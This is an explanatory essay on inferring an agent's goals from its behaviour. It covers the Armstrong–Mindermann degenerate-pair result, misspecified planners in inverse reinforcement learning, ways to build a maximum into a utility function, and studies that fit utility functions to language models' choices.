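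Armstrong and Mindermann describe the human by a *reward function*, which gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a *policy*, a complete description of what the human does in every situation. The planner contains all the human's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner turns that reward function into that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer would add no information.

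Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy.

Here are five pairs that would explain an output of 0.99 in the basic example:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Search a grid with step 0.01 for the highest score | U |
| Take the option with the highest score | 1 for the option 0.99, 0 for the rest |
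| Output 0.99 whatever the scores are | 0 for every option |
| Take the option with the lowest score | −1 for the option 0.99, 0 for the rest |
| Search a grid with step 0.01 for the lowest score | −U |

The second, third and fourth rows are versions of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. The last row reverses both parts of the first, so the agent wants the opposite of U and is as bad at getting it as the first agent is good at getting U.

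Offering the agent smaller menus doesn't eliminate the degenerate pairs. A reward function in this setting can depend on the situation, and each menu is a different situation, so we can fit a new spike to each choice.

In these terms, premise 2 assumes that the planner picks the option with the highest score, which leaves only reward functions like the one in the second row. It rules out U, because a planner that can only pick the highest-scoring option returns nothing when given U and the full menu. The objector's conclusion about what the agent wants therefore comes from an assumption about how well the agent plans.

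### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and argue that this favours the wrong pairs:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair is much simpler than the policy.
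2. Once we have the policy, building a degenerate pair takes only a few more instructions. So the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. A realistic account of a person also has to say how strong her biases are, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay for chocolate or for wine. This is information that the policy alone doesn't supply, so the realistic pair is more complex.

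The first two steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures. The conjecture may well be false for the grid program, whose real planner and objective take up only a few lines. But the pair with −U is about as short as the pair with U, so we can't use simplicity to determine even whether the program pursues high numbers or low ones, which we know because we can read the code.

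Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to an assistant that doesn't know which reward function to serve. Whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function would be at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't provide these assumptions, but people must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want. Premise 2 is a particularly strong normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann regard revealed preference as an often acceptable approximation, but they point out that a person can fail to reach an achievable goal without having wanted to fail.

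### Inference with the wrong planner

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, using a model of how the agent plans. Nobody has a perfect model of how people plan, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out, for each of the field's standard planner models, how much ambiguity about the reward function remains and exactly how an agent may depart from the model before the inference goes wrong.

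They also distinguish two uses of the inferred reward: copying an agent and learning its objective. For copying, the reward needn't be the agent's own, so a peak at 0.99 is good enough for the grid program with a step of 0.01. For learning the objective, that peak is wrong, and we find this out as soon as someone refines the grid.

An observer who thinks the grid program chose from every number up to 1 is wrong about its options. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and others, which found that such mistakes can be catastrophic for the inference in some cases. Similarly, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, notes that when information is missing from the observer's model, the learned reward can reflect the agent's beliefs and constraints. Here, the peak at 0.99 reflects the step of the grid.

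*Boltzmann rationality* is a standard planner model in which the agent chooses at random, with the probability of each option proportional to e^(βu). Here u is the option's utility and β measures how strongly the agent favours higher utilities. On the full menu of the basic example, with utility function U, the agent's picks average about 0.99 when β = 100 and about 0.999 when β = 1,000. The model therefore predicts definite behaviour from a utility function with no maximum, so an observer who uses it has no reason to infer from a pick of 0.99 that a maximum exists.

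Even this observer can't separate the scale of the utilities from the agent's degree of rationality, because doubling U and halving β leaves the behaviour unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) fixes the scale in advance for competitive games, and gives conditions under which the observer can then recover both the utilities and the degree of rationality. When an agent makes a series of choices over time, its behaviour identifies a reward function only up to a *potential*, a number attached to each situation (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). Adding the change in potential to the agent's reward whenever it moves between situations does not change its behaviour.

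*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. It considers an expert whose behaviour fits a reward slightly different from the true one, for instance because the expert is a little confused about the task. The learned reward then works in new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual error from limited data. But the result relies on random variation in the expert's choices and excludes deterministic experts such as the grid program. That program outputs the same number every time, so its behaviour doesn't show how close the next-best numbers were.

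Larger errors in the planner model are easy to miss. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the calculation still yields a well-defined reward when the agent doesn't follow the assumed model, but that reward need not be the agent's. Similarly, the objector's peak may be well defined without being a feature of the agent's own utility function.

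An agent may also improve while being observed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumed that their policies stay fixed. If the grid program divided its step by ten every day, it would output 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999. An observer who assumed that the program planned perfectly would conclude that its preferences were changing, although only its search was improving.

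### Building in a maximum

A programmer who accepts the objection might replace U with a function that has a maximum. Whether this would make the agent behave stupidly, which was the worry, depends on the function the programmer chooses.

The smallest edit is to raise U(1) to 1 or more. This puts the maximum at t = 1, so every repair of this kind makes the agent choose the option that was worth 0. The grid program also chooses t = 1 at every step size, since 1 is on all three grids. In the timed example, t = 1 stands for never spending the resource, so the repaired agent never spends it. The edit is right if the 0 was a typing error, but if that option really is worthless, the agent now aims for the worst outcome.

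A second repair caps the utility at 0.99, so that every number from 0.99 up to but not including 1 is equally good. The agent picks one of these and loses less than 0.01 of the original, uncapped utility compared with any other choice it could have made. The cap also makes the agent indifferent between 0.99 and 0.999, which matters little here.

When payoffs are unbounded, there is no limit to how much utility an agent can lose because of a cap. If the programmer caps the agent's utility at a million in Omega's natural-number offer, the agent may name a million when it could have had a billion or a trillion. The cap also distorts its choices between gambles. Offered 20,000 for certain or a 1 per cent chance of a billion, the agent values the gamble at 10,000 and takes the 20,000, even though the gamble was worth ten million by the original utilities.

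A third repair is to set a deadline. The agent in the timed example then waits until the last day allowed, so an observer who sees it act on day 10 learns that the deadline was day 10. This leaves the agent's utility about 0.001 short of 1. Any later deadline would have been better, so the programmer now faces the agent's original problem. The programmer may have a good reason to pick day 10, such as needing the result by then, but that reason comes from outside the utility function.

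The programmer can also leave U alone and change the search, telling it to stop at the first number within 0.01 of the supremum if the menu has no best option:

| Change to the program | What it chooses | Shortfall from 1 by the original utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Raise U(1) to 1 | t = 1 | 1 |
| Cap U at 0.99 | some number from 0.99 up to but not including 1 | at most 0.01 |
| Set a deadline on day 10 (timed example) | day 10 | about 0.001 |
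| Keep U and stop within 0.01 of the supremum | some number from 0.99 up to but not including 1 | at most 0.01 |

The second and fourth programs do equally well on the full menu, but the fourth still takes 0.999 when the only alternative is 0.99, so it seems better to write the stopping rule into the search than into the utilities. The programmer then avoids the stupid behaviour without pretending that the agent has a different objective. As before, such a margin works only when the utilities have an upper bound.

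### When training has no best result

Many programs learn their behaviour instead of using a written formula to search through options. In reinforcement learning, a training procedure adjusts the program so that it earns more reward. An *optimal policy* earns at least as much expected reward as any other policy, and some reward functions have no optimal policy.

Researchers' definitions allow for the possibility that no strategy attains the supremum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes "max" where the program has finitely many actions, as in all the algorithms it states, and uses the supremum where actions form a continuum. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) defines the value of a situation as the supremum of what strategies can achieve there, whether or not any strategy attains it. *Reachability for Partially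 Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) proves that some policy comes within ε of the best possible value, then uses the compactness of the set of controls to prove that an optimal policy exists.

Training still produces a policy when no policy is optimal. Suppose a program stores a single number θ and outputs t = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is always between 0 and 1. Its reward is U(t) = t. Training starts at θ = 0, where t = 0.5, and uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts θ in the direction that increases the reward. The reward rises with θ at a rate of t(1 − t), so θ keeps increasing, but more and more slowly as t approaches 1.

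If the nudges are very small, we can calculate how much training each output takes, counting one unit as the number of nudges multiplied by their size:

| Output | Units of training |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 108 |
| 0.999 | 1,013 |

Training never reaches a best policy, so the program's output depends on when someone stops the training. An observer who found the program after 108 units and assumed it had reached a maximum would put the peak at 0.99. After another 905 units, the same observer would put it at 0.999, although the reward function had not changed.

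This doesn't show that U is the trained program's own utility function. The program contains only θ and a formula for turning it into an output, so it has no way of choosing between 0.99 and 0.995 if we offer it just those two. U was part of the training procedure and explains how the program came to output 0.99. Other trained programs may well contain something that ranks options, but we can't assume that it matches the reward they were trained on.

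A policy that is nearly optimal overall can also be bad in situations it rarely meets. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a policy within ε of the optimum at the start need not stay within ε later. For example, if a situation comes up once in a thousand runs and the policy gives up a reward of 1 in it, the expected loss at the start is 0.001. Someone who saw the policy act there would get a very misleading idea of what it was trained to do.

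### Utilities fitted to language models

Nobody writes a utility function into a large language model, so researchers have tried to infer one from its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked which they preferred. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because a model with no clear preference often gives the same letter, A or B, whatever the order.

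They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the language model prefers x to y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the chance is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

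These utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Every list of paintings has one with the highest fitted utility, so a lack of a maximum can't explain the remaining answers. Either the fitted utilities were wrong or the models didn't choose what they ranked highest. Premise 2 allows only the first explanation.

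Later studies make it less clear that a model has a single ranking of outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. They compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one against the same alternative. GPT-5.4 did so across all seven versions in 41.3 per cent of cases without reasoning and 58.6 per cent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1 per cent without reasoning and 74.3 per cent with it. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. Even so, the results suggest that a utility function that fits the original list may not predict choices between slightly altered outcomes.

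*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that a model's judgements about items and about priced offers don't agree with a single dollar value for each item. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers have to test for consistency because a language model's architecture supplies numbers that determine its choices but doesn't guarantee that those numbers behave like stable preferences.

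Utilities that predict a model's choices well may not describe what motivates it in other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better work, because what they wrote after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of its comparisons.

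None of these experiments could show whether a language model's utility function has a maximum on an infinite set of options. Researchers can test only finitely many outcomes, and a finite list of fitted utilities always has a maximum. The list would have one even if the model preferred some untested outcome to every outcome on the list, and another untested outcome to that one. Tests of the axioms of expected utility have the same limit when they assume a finite set of outcomes, as in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026).

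Mazeika and colleagues come closest to an infinite set when they vary quantities. For N units of some good, such as N lives saved, they fit the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

which often matches the fitted utilities very closely. If a is positive, this curve has no maximum, because doubling N always adds about 0.69a. But the researchers chose the logarithm, and they fitted it to a limited range of quantities. A curve that follows theirs up to the largest quantity tested and is flat from there on fits the same data equally well and has a maximum. The two curves disagree only about quantities that nobody asked about.

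Asking about larger quantities would move the point where the curves diverge, but there would always be such a point. If a model kept preferring the larger quantity however far the researchers went, that would still be some evidence for a ranking without a top, because the model's choices would have contradicted the flat curve at every stage where someone had proposed one.

Measuring the model's internal activity does not avoid the problem the way reading the grid program's code did. Mazeika and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict an outcome's fitted utility from that activity, and in larger models their predictions came close to the fitted utilities. A probe can assign a number to any outcome you can describe to the model, including quantities far beyond the tested range. But the researchers calibrated the probes on the same finite set of choices, so a probe's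 number for an enormous quantity is also an extrapolation.
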